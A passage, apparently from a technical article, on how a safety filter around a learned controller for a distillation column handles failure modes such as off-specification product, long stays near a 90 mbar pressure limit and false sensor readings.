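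| Steam moved the wrong way for purity | Shrunk, but the product can still go off specification | Remains, because it does not threaten the 90 mbar limit |
| Hours spent just below the limit | Remains | Remains, and may increase if the policy keeps pushing against the filter |
| Setpoint that suits a false reading | Remains | Removed only if the filter's own readings reveal the danger |

The devices add their own rows to the worksheet, such as an engineer widening a limit during an upset and forgetting to restore it. They also don't limit how often they have to intervene. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) explains that in a filter with a feasible backup, the constraints hold for any policy, but the policy determines how often its own actions reach the plant. A retrained policy could therefore trigger the column's filter ten times as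 often without breaking the limit, and the plant would lose much of the controller's benefit.

The any-signal review is worth doing first because it can remove severe deviations without knowledge of the network. The team can then focus on product quality, false readings and long stays near a limit, where the controller's behaviour still matters.
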